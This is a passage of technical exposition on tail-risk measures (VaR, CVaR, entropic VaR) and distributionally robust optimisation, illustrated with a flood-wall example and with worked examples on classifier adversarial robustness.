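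A designer who needs the tail average to be right can add a second ambiguity set around P, though this may raise the CVaR considerably. If that set is an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius r, CVaR at 0.95 rises by 20r, according to a formula in *A note on robust convex risk measures* (Righi, 2024).

### When risks combine

Two independent components each cause a loss of 100 with probability 0.04. Alone, each has a VaR of 0 at the 0.95 level, because 0.04 is within the tolerated 0.05. Together they cause no loss with probability 0.9216, a loss of 100 with probability 0.0768 and a loss of 200 with probability 0.0016. The probability of no loss is now below 0.95, so the pair has a VaR of 100 even though each component meets the 0.95 level alone.

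The CVaR of one component is 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80. For the pair, the worst 5% includes all the double failures and 4.84 percentage points of single failures, so CVaR is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2. This is less than 160, the sum of the two separate CVaRs, as subadditivity, the first axiom of coherence, requires. The dual form explains why CVaR is always subadditive. When the components are assessed separately, an adversary can choose the worst distribution for each one, but when they are assessed together, the adversary must use a single distribution for both.

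In *Subadditivity re–examined*, Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) tested VaR in theory and in simulations and found it subadditive for most practical applications. They see no reason to adopt a more complicated measure solely to guarantee subadditivity. In the example, too, the violation occurs only at levels between 0.9216 and 0.96. But their finding is less reassuring for machines and classifiers than for a portfolio whose value moves smoothly, because machine and classifier failures often cause rare, large, all-or-nothing losses like those that produce the violation in the example.

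The same example shows why VaR is hard to minimise. Suppose a lender divides 100 between two borrowers, who default independently with probability 0.04 and then repay nothing. If a share x goes to the first borrower, the two measures at 0.95 are

VaR = 100 × min(x, 1 − x)

CVaR = 23.2 + 56.8 × max(x, 1 − x)

VaR is 0 if all the money goes to one borrower and rises to 50 for an equal split. It has a minimum at each end, so a downhill search ends at x = 0 or x = 1, depending on where it starts. CVaR falls from 80 at either end to a single minimum of 51.6 at the equal split.

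The number of such dips can grow with more assets. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) cite earlier work in which VaR calculated from scenarios had multiple local extrema. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) studies the requirement that a loss stay within a limit with a given probability, which is the same as a limit on VaR. Under this requirement, a mixture of two acceptable decisions can be unacceptable, even when the loss is linear in the decision and in the perturbation. For instance, if the lender must keep VaR below 10, shares of 0.05 and 0.95 are both acceptable but 0.5 is not. There are exceptions, including normally distributed losses.

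One general way around the difficulty is to draw many random perturbations and require an acceptable loss on every one. This is simple and does not depend on the form of P, but it can take very many draws. For 200 decision variables, a tolerated fraction of 0.01 and 99% confidence, a formula that Nemirovski and Shapiro quote gives 285,063 draws.

### Minimising CVaR

Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula for CVaR that does not require anyone to calculate VaR first:

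CVaR_α(θ) = min over t of { t + (1/ρ) × E_P[max(ℓ(θ, δ) − t, 0)] }

t can be read as a reserve the town sets aside at the start of the year. If the loss exceeds the reserve, the town has to raise the difference on emergency terms, paying 20 euros for each euro it is short. With a reserve of 1 the expected total is 23, with 5 it is 19, and with 20 it is 28.

An extra euro of reserve costs one euro and saves 20 whenever the loss is larger than the reserve, so it is worth adding as long as the probability of such a loss is above 0.05. The minimum is at VaR because VaR is the smallest reserve for which that probability is 0.05 or less.

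The formula is mainly useful for choosing θ, because a computer can minimise over θ and t together. If the loss is convex in θ and the allowed decisions form a convex set, the joint problem is convex, so any local minimum is global. With N sampled perturbations and a loss that is linear in θ, the problem becomes a linear programme. Each sample k adds a variable u_k that must be at least zero and at least ℓ(θ, δ_k) − t, and the programme minimises t + (u_1 + … + u_N)/(ρN). A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so a local minimum is no longer guaranteed to be global, but as Robey and colleagues note, the search over t remains convex.

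Minimising CVaR also gives the VaR of the chosen decision, but other decisions may have a lower VaR. In the lender's problem, the equal split has the lowest CVaR, 51.6, but the highest VaR of any split, 50. Rockafellar and Uryasev reason that a decision with a low CVaR should also have a low VaR, because CVaR is never below VaR, but this example shows how weak that assurance can be.

VaR and CVaR do not conflict when losses are normally distributed. At the 0.95 level, VaR is the mean plus 1.64 standard deviations, and CVaR is the mean plus 2.06. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that, for such losses, minimising VaR, CVaR or the variance leads to the same portfolio if the level is at least 0.5 and the required return is a binding constraint. The choice of measure matters when losses are skewed or come in lumps.

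### What "tightest convex bound" means

Robey and colleagues call CVaR the tightest convex upper bound on VaR and cite Nemirovski and Shapiro, whose result is more specific. A designer may want the loss ℓ to exceed a limit c with probability at most ρ. That probability is the average of a step function that is 0 when the loss is at most c and 1 when it is above c. Nemirovski and Shapiro replace the step with a convex function ψ((ℓ − c)/s), where s is a positive scale and ψ is non-negative, never decreases, equals 1 at zero and exceeds 1 above zero. This function is never below the step, so if its average is at most ρ, the probability of exceeding c is too.

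A convex function lies above its tangent, so ψ(z) is at least 1 + az, where a is its slope at zero. It is also at least 0. Changing a has the same effect as changing s, so the lowest function of this kind is max(1 + z, 0). The condition becomes

E_P[max(1 + (ℓ − c)/s, 0)] ≤ ρ

Multiplying by s/ρ and writing t for c − s turns this into t + (1/ρ) × E_P[max(ℓ − t, 0)] ≤ c, whose left side is the expression in the minimisation formula. A suitable t exists when CVaR is at most c. Stanford University's lecture slides *Chance Constrained Optimization* derive the same condition from Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that a non-negative quantity is large.

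CVaR is thus the best bound this construction can produce, but it can be far above VaR. If the town will accept a loss above 10 in at most 5% of years, its wall qualifies, since VaR is 5. The wall would fail a limit of 10 on CVaR, which is 19. Hong, Hu and Zhang (2014) report that replacing a VaR constraint with a CVaR constraint sometimes leads to solutions that perform poorly. Any design that meets the CVaR limit also meets the same limit on VaR, but a designer who only needs to limit the failure rate may end up with more protection than necessary.

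In classification, suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. If a fraction p of the perturbations around an image cause an error, CVaR is p/ρ until p reaches ρ and 1 from there on. It reflects how frequent the errors are but not how severe, because every error has the same loss. Suppose one classifier errs on 2% of the perturbations around every image, while another errs on 20% of them around a tenth of the images and on none elsewhere. Both have an average error rate of 2%. At the 0.95 level (ρ = 0.05), VaR averages 0 for the first classifier and 0.1 for the second, while CVaR averages 0.4 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the two measures rank the classifiers in opposite orders. With a graded loss, which is larger for a confident mistake than for a narrow one, CVaR also reflects the severity of errors.

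### Other measures between the average and the worst case

CVaR is one of several measures that move from the average towards the worst case as a parameter increases. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use the L^q norm of a non-negative loss:

(E_P[ℓ^q])^(1/q)

At q = 1 this is the expected loss, and it approaches the essential supremum as q grows. They argue that neither extreme is satisfactory for Gaussian noise, because the worst case has little meaning when the noise can be arbitrarily large, and the average underweights small regions of high loss.

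The exponentially tilted loss, which finance calls entropic risk, does a similar job with a parameter λ:

(1/λ) × log E_P[exp(λℓ)]

The entropic risk measure approaches the expected loss as λ falls to 0 and the essential supremum of the loss as λ grows. Jin and colleagues present its dual form alongside that of CVaR. Unlike CVaR's, it has no cap on the density ratio between the adversary's distribution Q and the reference distribution P. The adversary may choose any Q that gives zero probability to events with zero probability under P, but a penalty is subtracted from the expected loss under Q. The penalty is 1/λ times the relative entropy, which is the average under Q of the logarithm of the density ratio. For the town at λ = 0.06, the least favourable distribution gives a breach a probability of 0.64, which is 129 times its probability under P. CVaR at 0.95 allows a ratio of at most 20.

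Robey and colleagues object that q and λ are hard to choose because neither has a clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting model. The flood wall example supports this objection. With the original losses, values of q and λ that nearly match the CVaR of 19 are easy to find, but they no longer match the CVaR when the cost of a breach changes.

| Measure | Breach costs 100 | Breach costs 10,000 |
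|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.95 | 19 | 1,009 |
| L^q norm, q = 3.2 | 19.2 | 1,910 |
| Tilted loss, λ = 0.06 | 19.0 | 9,912 |

The tilted loss approaches the worst-case loss as λ grows. It depends on the product of λ and the loss, so changing the unit from millions of euros to thousands requires a different λ. With the L^q norm, q can stay the same when the unit changes.

Entropic VaR, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *PRASS*, use to train classifiers, removes the need to choose λ:

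min over λ > 0 of (1/λ) × log( E_P[exp(λℓ)] / ρ )

Entropic VaR is the tightest upper bound on VaR that can be obtained from the Chernoff inequality, an exponential version of Markov's inequality. It is never below CVaR at the same tolerated fraction and never above the essential supremum. For the town at ρ = 0.05, entropic VaR is 68.9, compared with 5 for VaR, 19 for CVaR and 100 for the essential supremum. Zhang and colleagues prefer it to CVaR because it takes account of every outcome, not only the tail. That advantage is small here, since raising the loss in a quiet year from 1 to 2 would leave CVaR unchanged and increase entropic VaR by only about 0.3. The larger difference is that entropic VaR is much more cautious than CVaR at the same ρ.

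### Choosing the level

Most users choose α by convention. Rockafellar and Uryasev list 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the usual values. Embrechts and Wang give a typical range of 0.95 to 0.999 for regulation, and 0.9997 for economic capital, the amount a firm calculates it needs to survive extreme losses. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) object to setting the size of an ambiguity set by convention, because there is no reason to expect a figure like 95%, chosen without reference to the data or the objective, to produce good results on new data. The criticism also applies to CVaR, because α determines the size of an ambiguity set by capping the density ratio.

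It is better to start from what α has to represent. If it stands for how often the town can bear a bad year, 0.95 means one year in 20 and 0.9997 means one in about 3,300. But α can also stand for how far the probabilities may be wrong, in which case it should be chosen by the cap, and the levels are lower. Engineers who trust their probabilities to within a factor of 2 need only α = 0.5, and a factor of 10 corresponds to 0.90. The town's CVaR at 0.90 is 12, which would have covered the expected loss of 6.6 from the engineers' tenfold error about breaches.

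Gotoh and colleagues recommend solving the problem for a range of ambiguity-set sizes and plotting each solution's expected loss against its sensitivity to errors in P. A designer using CVaR can similarly find the best decision at several levels and record the expected loss and tail loss of each. The designer can then choose the level beyond which a further reduction in tail loss no longer justifies the increase in expected loss.

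Checking neighbouring levels also helps, particularly for VaR. The town's VaR is 5 at α = 0.98 and 20 at α = 0.981, whereas its CVaR only moves from 40 to 41.1. Estimates are also less reliable at very high levels, because few samples fall that far into the tail. A designer can use several levels at once. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* describes setting CVaR limits at different levels to shape the whole distribution of losses. The town could, for example, put one limit on the average loss in the worst 10% of years and another on the average loss in the worst 1%.

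The same confidence level α does not set the same standard for VaR and CVaR. For normally distributed losses, CVaR at α = 0.975 is 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, almost the same as VaR at α = 0.99, which is 2.33. Replacing VaR with CVaR while keeping α at 0.99 therefore also tightens the standard.

Notation can also cause mistakes, because some papers attach the level to the symbol and others attach the tolerated fraction. At one point, Robey and colleagues equate their ρ-essential supremum with the ρ-quantile of the loss, although by their own definition it is the (1 − ρ)-quantile. A quick way to check a CVaR formula before using it is to set the tolerated fraction to 1, which should give the expected loss.

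## Setting up distributionally robust optimisation: the set of distributions and its size

CVaR guards against one kind of error in P, where P understates no probability by more than a fixed factor. The town's engineers may instead trust the average of their flood records but not the tail, or suspect that every recorded water level is off by a few centimetres. DRO lets them turn such a belief into an ambiguity set. They choose the set's shape, which determines the errors it covers, and then its radius. A useful way to compare shapes is to take a failure with probability p under P and find how likely it becomes under the worst distribution in the set.

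### Fixing the moments

The oldest ambiguity sets contain every distribution with a given mean, or with a given mean and variance. Suppose the engineers know only that the yearly cost is never negative and averages 2.1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a cost of 100 or more is at most 2.1/100, or 2.1%. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this inequality is the solution of a DRO problem, because one distribution in the set reaches the bound. In that distribution, the cost is 100 with probability 0.021 and zero with probability 0.979. If the engineers also know that the cost is never below 1, the bound falls to 1.1/99, or 1.1%. The probability in the original figures is 0.5%.

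Specifying the variance as well as the mean can still leave the worst-case probability far above that of a normal distribution. If a wall's top is 4 standard deviations above the mean water level, normally distributed levels reach it with probability 0.003%. Over all distributions with the same mean and variance, the probability can be as high as 1/(1 + 4²), or 5.9%. The distribution that gives this probability has only two water levels, one exactly at the top of the wall and the other a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean. Real rivers don't behave like that, but moment sets always include such distributions. More data doesn't remove them, because even exact knowledge of the mean and variance doesn't determine the rest of the distribution.

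In practice the moments are estimates. Delage and Ye's method, described by Kuhn and colleagues, allows the mean to vary within an ellipsoid around its estimate and puts an upper limit on the covariance. With enough independent samples, the designer can choose the ellipsoid's size and the covariance limit so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence.

A related kind of set fixes the distribution of each component but not how the components depend on each other. The two components in the CVaR example have a joint CVaR of 103.2 if they fail independently. If nothing is known about the dependence, the worst case is that they always fail together, which gives a CVaR of 160, the sum of their separate CVaRs. This set suits a designer who has tested each component alone but never the whole system.

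### Limiting the change in probabilities

A second family of sets starts from P and limits how much another distribution Q can differ from it. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to any one event, so in a total variation ball of radius r, the failure probability p can rise by at most r. The adversary moves probability r from harmless outcomes to harmful ones, which makes the worst-case failure probability p + r, or 1 if that is smaller.

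The corresponding calculation for relative entropy has one more step. Let q be the failure probability under Q. The adversary uses up the least relative entropy by scaling all the failures by the same factor, q/p, and all the other outcomes by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The relative entropy is then

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This grows as q rises above p, so the worst-case failure probability is the value of q at which it equals r. This value has no simple formula, but a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval.

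The chi-squared divergence is the average under P of (w − 1)², where w is the density ratio. The same scaling argument gives (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), and setting this to r gives q = p + √(r p(1 − p)). Swapping P and Q in the relative entropy gives what Kuhn and colleagues call the likelihood ambiguity set. It contains the distributions under which data with the frequencies in P would not be too unlikely.

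| Ambiguity set | Worst case for p = 0.005 | Worst case for p = 10^-6 | Worst case for p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 20 | 10% | 0.002% | 0 |
| Total variation, r = 0.05 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Relative entropy, r = 0.05 | 4.1% | 0.64% | 0 |
| Chi-squared, r = 0.05 | 2.1% | 0.022% | 0 |
| Likelihood, r = 0.05 | 6.6% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

A radius of 0.05 means something different in each row, so the figures in one column do not show which set is more cautious in general. The change along each row is more informative. Under total variation, the worst-case probability is almost the same for a failure with probability 1 in 200 under P as for one with probability zero. Under relative entropy, it depends weakly on p, falling only about sixfold when p falls by a factor of 5,000.

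### The price of certain failure

The adversary can make failure certain once the radius of the entropy ball reaches −ln p, because at q = 1 the second term of the entropy formula vanishes and the first becomes −ln p. A ball at least this large contains P conditioned on failure, a distribution under which the system always fails.

Making a breach of probability 0.005 certain takes a relative entropy of at least 5.3. The minimum is 13.8 for a failure of probability 10^-6, and 64.5 for the image noise that crosses a linear classifier's boundary with probability 10^-28 (the earlier 93 bits, in natural logarithms). Each halving of the probability p adds only 0.69, so rarity gives weak protection against an adversary limited by relative entropy. Under the chi-squared divergence the minimum is (1 − p)/p, which is 199 for the breach and nearly a million for the failure of probability 10^-6. Under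 total variation it is 1 − p, which hardly changes as a rare failure becomes rarer.

Entropic VaR at tolerated fraction ρ is the worst-case expected loss over an entropy ball of radius −ln ρ. At ρ = 0.05 the radius is 3.0, but making a breach certain would require a radius of 5.3. The adversary can therefore raise the probability of a breach to at most 0.68, which is why the town's entropic VaR in the discussion of CVaR is 68.9 instead of 100.

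As p falls to zero, −ln p grows without limit. No entropy ball, however large, contains a distribution that gives any probability to an event P rules out. Putting probability m on an outcome that has probability s under P gives a density ratio of m/s and contributes about m × ln(m/s) to the relative entropy, which becomes infinite as s shrinks to zero. The contribution to total variation only approaches m/2, so a total variation ball can contain such distributions. Many papers on total variation exclude them by requiring Q to give probability zero wherever P does.

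For the town, that rule makes a large difference. With a total variation radius of 0.05, the adversary takes probability 0.05 from quiet years and moves it to the worst available outcome. If this is a breach costing 100, the expected loss is 7.05. If the adversary can also choose the sluice gates, which P rules out and which cost 1,000, it is 52.05. Kuhn and colleagues give the general formula:

r × (supremum of the loss) + (1 − r) × (average loss over the worst fraction 1 − r)

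Even a small total variation ball therefore gives the supremum some weight.

Events of probability zero are common in practice because P is often the empirical distribution, which gives each of N recorded cases probability 1/N and everything else probability zero. An entropy or chi-squared ball around it can only reweight the recorded cases. That may be enough if the concern is that some groups of customers are too rare in the data, but it doesn't account for a flood higher than any on record. Distributions in the likelihood set can give positive probability to unrecorded outcomes, provided the designer has listed those outcomes in Δ. The worst-case probability at p = 0 is then 1 − e^(−r). No finite radius makes failure certain, because every distribution in the set must give positive probability to each outcome that has positive probability under P.

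All these sets have a weakness when the loss records only success or failure, because DRO then changes the reported failure probability but not the decision. The worst-case failure probability depends on the decision only through p and never falls when p rises, so the decision with the lowest p also has the lowest worst case. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) cites a proof by Hu and co-authors that training this way gives the same classifiers as minimising the ordinary error rate. Similarly, a limit on the worst-case failure probability is equivalent to a stricter limit on p. Keeping the worst case below 5% over an entropy ball of radius 0.05, for example, means keeping p below 0.81%. With graded losses, such as the town's, these sets can change the decision, because the adversary gives more weight to worse failures.

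### Limiting how far probability moves

A Wasserstein ball limits the distance that probability moves. In the order-1 version, the adversary may rearrange P in any way that keeps the average distance moved within r. To raise the failure probability, the adversary starts with the harmless outcomes nearest to failure, since they are the cheapest to move. If every harmless outcome is the same distance a from failure, the worst-case failure probability is

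p + r/a

or 1 if that is smaller. Suppose the wall fails when the year's highest water level reaches its top, p is 0.005 and r is 5 centimetres. If the water stops a metre short in every other year, the worst-case probability is 5.5%. If it stops two metres short, the probability is 3%. The formula also works for p = 0, so the adversary can reach an event that has never happened, at a price that depends on how near it is. Total variation is the special case in which any two different outcomes are a distance of 1 apart.

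Unlike the divergences, this set can favour one decision over another with the same p, because a decision does better if it keeps harmless outcomes well away from failure. However, the designer has to define distance. Metres of water are a natural choice for river levels, but the flood records give no way to measure how far an ordinary year is from one in which someone opens the sluice gates.

For graded losses there is sometimes a simple formula. If outcomes can lie anywhere in space and the loss is convex with a steepest slope of L, the worst-case expected loss over an order-1 ball is

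E_P[ℓ(θ, z)] + r × L

where z is the outcome. If damage never rises by more than €4 million per metre of water but reaches that slope at high levels, a radius of 5 centimetres adds €0.2 million to the expected cost. No single distribution usually attains this value. The adversary approaches it by moving an ever smaller share of the probability ever further up the slope, which again may mean rivers of impossible depth. For logistic regression, a standard linear method of classification, L is the size of the weight vector. Adding r times that size to the training loss is therefore an exact form of DRO if the adversary can change the inputs but not the labels, and statisticians were already adding such penalties for other reasons.

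### Adversarial robustness as a form of DRO

The order k of a Wasserstein distance determines how heavily it penalises long moves. The adversary must keep the average of distance^k at or below r^k. As k grows, the penalty on long moves increases, and in the limit the adversary can move every outcome by up to r, but no further. This limit, the infinity-Wasserstein distance, connects DRO to the adversarial robustness of classifiers.

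Let P be the distribution of the data, for example the images that users submit, and let z be one image with its label. Kuhn and colleagues prove that

sup over Q within infinity-Wasserstein distance r of P of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)] = E_P[ sup over z′ within r of z of ℓ(θ, z′) ]

The average loss cannot exceed the right-hand side because an image that starts at z ends within r of z, so its loss is at most the largest loss in that neighbourhood. The adversary can reach this bound by moving every image to the worst point in its neighbourhood. The proof assumes that the space of outcomes is closed and bounded and that the loss never jumps downwards at a limit point, so that a worst point exists.

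The right-hand side is the average adversarial loss, which adversarial training tries to minimise. With δ = z′ − z, the supremum is over the perturbation set Δ, a ball of radius r around zero. The only distribution in the formula is P, which describes how often each image arrives, and a developer can usually sample from it. This version of DRO therefore does not require knowing how an attacker behaves. But because the loss is averaged over images, a classifier with a low adversarial loss can still be easy to attack on a few of them.

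A small change to the set covers an adversary who can also corrupt part of the data. In a Lévy–Prokhorov ball of radius r, the adversary can move every outcome by up to r and then move a fraction r of the probability anywhere. The worst-case failure probability is the probability that an outcome lies within r of failure, plus r. The set depends on the units of distance because r is both a distance and a fraction. Changing from metres to centimetres multiplies distances by 100 but does not change fractions.

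### When an average budget is the stricter demand

At the same radius r, DRO with an order-1 Wasserstein ball is more demanding than worst-case robustness, even though it constrains distributions instead of guarding against every perturbation. The order-1 ball contains every distribution in the infinity-Wasserstein ball, since moves that are all at most r also average at most r. It also contains distributions that require some moves larger than r, as long as the average stays within r.

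Suppose a classifier labels ten equally likely points correctly. Three of them are at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 from the decision boundary, and the rest are further away. An adversary who can move each point by at most 0.1 flips none of them. If the limit of 0.1 applies to the average movement instead, the adversary can move the points by a total of 10 × 0.1 = 1. The three nearest points are a total of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 from the boundary, so the adversary can flip all three by leaving the other seven where they are, which makes the worst-case error rate 30%.

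| Limit on movement, r = 0.1 | Points the adversary can flip | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 (average distance) | 3 | 30% |
| Order 2 (average squared distance) | 1.67 | 16.7% |
| Order 4 | 0.63 | 6.3% |
| Infinity (each point separately) | 0 | 0% |

The fractions arise because the adversary can move part of a point's probability. At order 2, for example, the total budget is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Moving the nearest point uses 0.04, and the remaining 0.06 is enough to move two thirds of the next point's probability, since moving all of it would use 0.09.

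The two limits can also rank classifiers differently. Suppose a second classifier has one point at distance 0.05 and nine at distance 1. With a limit of 0.1 per point, its error rate is 10% and the first classifier's is zero. With an average limit of 0.1, the adversary has a total distance of 1 to use across the ten points. It uses 0.05 on the near point and the remaining 0.95 to move 95% of another point's probability mass, so the second classifier's error rate is 19.5%, against 30% for the first.

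The right limit depends on what restrains the adversary. If every altered image has to look normal to a person, each one has its own limit, and a smaller change to one image does not allow a larger change to another. An average limit suits an adversary who has a fixed total of money or labour and can concentrate it on the easiest targets. It also suits a drifting population, in which a few cases may change a lot while most stay the same.

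Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that the average limit is closely related to CVaR. Here short distances are the bad outcomes, so the relevant CVaR is the average distance to the boundary among the closest fraction ρ of points. The worst-case error rate over an order-1 ball of radius r is at most ρ exactly when

ρ × (average distance among the closest fraction ρ) ≥ r

In the example, the closest 30% of points have an average distance of 1/3, and 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, which is the radius. Training a classifier to minimise the worst-case error rate therefore pushes the most exposed points away from the boundary as a group. The fraction ρ in this group is the lowest worst-case error rate that any available classifier can reach at radius r, so it is not a separate choice.

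With a small enough radius, the same objective selects the classifier with the largest margin. Suppose the largest margin that any classifier can achieve on ten equally likely points is 0.2, with every point on the correct side. For any radius r below 0.02, the adversary cannot flip even one whole point, and the worst-case error rate is r divided by the margin. This rate is lowest for the classifier with the largest margin, at 5% when r = 0.01. A limit of 0.01 per point does not distinguish between classifiers with margins above 0.01, because they all have an adversarial error rate of zero. The training algorithm then determines which of them a developer gets.

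For linear classifiers, Ho-Nguyen and Wright reformulate the problem so that ordinary software can be applied to it. The developer minimises r times the size of the weight vector plus the average ramp loss. The ramp loss is 1 for a wrong label and falls linearly to 0 as the classifier's score for the right label rises from 0 to 1. Because it never exceeds 1, a badly mislabelled training point counts no more than any other error. The more common hinge loss keeps growing with the size of the error, and it worked less well on mislabelled data in the experiments. The ramp loss is not convex, so a descent method could stop at a poor local minimum. Standard methods seemed to find the global minimum in the experiments, and the paper proves that there is no other stationary point for a certain class of spherically symmetric distributions.

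### Putting a price on movement

Neural networks are harder. Finding the worst perturbation within a fixed distance is NP-hard for networks with the common ReLU activation, whose output has sharp corners, so a search may miss it. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoided the fixed limit by charging the adversary for movement. Each data point z has a surrogate loss

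φ(θ, z) = sup over z′ of { ℓ(θ, z′) − γ × c(z′, z) }

where c is the cost of moving z to z′, usually the squared distance, and γ is the price per unit of cost. The cost of changing a label is infinite, which leaves the adversary only the inputs to alter. A designer can also make it infinite for all pixels outside a small patch, to represent someone who can only put a sticker on a sign.

A one-dimensional example shows why the penalty helps. Suppose that moving a point by u changes its loss from 0.5 to 0.5 + u + u², and the adversary pays a penalty of γu². With γ = 3, the adversary maximises 0.5 + u − 2u², which has a single peak at u = 0.25 that gradient ascent can find. As γ falls towards 1, the best move grows without limit, and at γ ≤ 1 there is no peak. In general, a large enough γ outweighs the curvature of the loss if the loss is smooth, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations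 in place of ReLU.

The developer then alternates between moving a data point to increase the loss minus the charge, using 15 gradient steps in the experiments, and updating the network's parameters to reduce the loss at the moved point. This took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

The designer does not set a radius in this method. It comes out as the average cost of the moves the adversary chose, which is 0.25² = 0.0625 in the example. But the surrogate gives an upper bound for every radius r, measured in units of c:

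worst-case expected loss ≤ γ × r + E_P[φ(θ, z)]

In the example φ is 0.625 at every point. At r = 0.0625 the bound is 3 × 0.0625 + 0.625 = 0.8125, which equals the loss after a move of 0.25. At r = 0.01 the bound is 0.655 while the true worst case is 0.61, so the certificate holds but is loose. Choosing the multiplier on r, here 3, separately for each radius would remove the slack.

Sinha and colleagues note that the bound also covers an adversary limited to r at each point, because any such attack also keeps the average within r. The bound may be far from tight in that case, as the gap between 30% and 0% for the ten points suggests. On handwritten digits, the penalty on perturbations was high enough to make the surrogate problem concave at 98% of the training points. Larger perturbations require a lower penalty, and the method then loses its guarantee and becomes a heuristic like its competitors.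 It performed worse than they did against large attacks.

The certificate for new data also contains a term for sampling error, which grows like √(m/n) for a model with m parameters and n training points. With a million parameters and 60,000 images, this term is about 4 before any constants, whereas an error rate cannot exceed 1. Sinha and colleagues concede that such bounds may be too large to be practical where security is critical. They suggest calculating the surrogate on a separate test set instead, which gives a valid bound for those test examples but not for the population they came from.

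### Choosing the radius

One reason to use DRO is that P comes from a limited sample. The decision that looks best on the sample usually does worse on new data, because the search favours decisions whose losses happen to be low on that sample. If the ambiguity set contains the true distribution with 95% confidence, then with the same confidence the worst-case expected loss is at least the true expected loss for every decision at once, including the one the designer picks. The radius can shrink as the sample grows.

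With the chi-squared divergence, the worst-case expected loss over a ball of radius r is the mean loss plus √r standard deviations, provided this requires no negative probabilities. Setting r = 2.71/N gives the mean plus 1.645 standard errors, the usual upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The town's losses have a standard deviation of 7.4, so with N = 200 years of records that match the engineers' probabilities, the radius is 0.0135 and the worst-case expected loss is 2.96, compared with a mean of 2.1.

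This protection fails when rare losses dominate. If a breach has an annual probability of 0.005, a 200-year record contains none 37% of the time. If the other outcomes occur at their usual rates, such a record has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of only 2.5. The worst-case expected loss is 1.9, which is below the true expected loss of 2.1. The missing breach lowers both the mean and the allowance for error, and every distribution in the chi-squared ball gives a breach zero probability.

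A likelihood set can give positive probability to a breach that has never been observed, if the engineers include a breach in Δ. An event with annual probability q has probability (1 − q)^N of not occurring in N years, which is above 5% when −ln(1 − q) is less than 3.0/N. For N = 200, a likelihood set of radius 3.0/N therefore allows annual breach probabilities up to 1.5%, the range that 200 years without a breach does not rule out at the 5% level. The worst-case expected loss is then at least 3.07, well above the true value.

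Kuhn and colleagues report that the best radius for the set depends on the guarantee the designer needs. For a fixed level of confidence, a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of data points, gives the least conservative valid bound in large samples. If the probability that the bound is violated must instead fall exponentially with N, like e^(−rN), the best radius is a constant r. Their survey describes the statistical properties of DRO as underexplored.

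It can take an impractical amount of data for a small Wasserstein ball to contain the true distribution. In d > 2 dimensions, the order-1 Wasserstein distance between a sample of size N and the true distribution generally shrinks only like N^(−1/d). Halving the radius therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data in 10 dimensions, and for images of 3,072 numbers no data set would be large enough. However, a designer only needs the worst-case loss to exceed the true loss for the decisions under consideration, which is possible even if the ball doesn't contain the true distribution. For one fixed decision, the sampling error of the average loss shrinks like 1/√N in any number of dimensions, so a much smaller radius can suffice. Considering many decisions requires a larger allowance, which introduces a term like √(m/n).

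Many designers avoid these formulas and choose the radius that gives the lowest average loss on held-out data. This is reasonable for sampling error, but held-out data from the same source can't be used to predict how that source will change. A radius meant to cover such a change has to come from knowledge of what could change, and it should not shrink as the sample grows. For total variation, the designer can ask what fraction of cases might come from a different source. For an infinity-Wasserstein ball, the radius is the largest change an attacker can make to one input, which can't be estimated from unaltered data.

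## Adding a random covariate: who sees it, and when

An image classifier under attack faces a random image, called the covariate, and an alteration that an adversary chooses. A covariate could also be the weather on the day of a decision, the true label of an image or a coin toss. With the same perturbation set, an adversary can do very different amounts of damage depending on whether they see the covariate before acting.

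### Matching a coin

Let the covariate X be a fair coin. The adversary names a side, and the loss is 1 if it matches the coin and 0 otherwise. An adversary who sees the coin first always matches it, so the expected loss is 1. One who has to name a side before the toss matches it half the time. In symbols, with δ for the side named:

E[sup over δ of ℓ(θ, X, δ)] = 1

sup over δ of E[ℓ(θ, X, δ)] = 1/2

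The first quantity is always at least as large as the second, because for any fixed δ, the loss at each X is at most the largest loss at that X, and this remains true after averaging over X. The difference is how much the adversary gains by seeing X. An adversary who sees only a signal S can achieve E[sup over δ of E[ℓ | S]], which lies between the two quantities. For example, someone with a tip that is right 80% of the time gets 0.8.

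The true output Y can be a covariate too. Many studies of attacks assume that the adversary knows Y, but *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) assumes that the adversary sees only the input. Suppose an altered input can move a prediction by up to 1 either side of the true average for that input, and Y is 1 above or 1 below that average with equal probability. An adversary who knows Y moves the prediction away from it and causes a squared error of 4 every time. One who doesn't know Y has to guess the direction, so the squared error is 0 or 4, with a mean of 2. Even this adversary needs to know the true average at each input, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

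### When the adversary can treat each input separately

An adversary who sees X follows a rule δ(X) that assigns a perturbation to each input. Searching over rules sounds much harder than searching over perturbations, but usually it isn't, because

sup over rules of E[ℓ(θ, X, δ(X))] = E[sup over δ of ℓ(θ, X, δ)]

The adversary can build its rule by finding the worst perturbation for each input separately. Adversarial training relies on this when it attacks one training image at a time.

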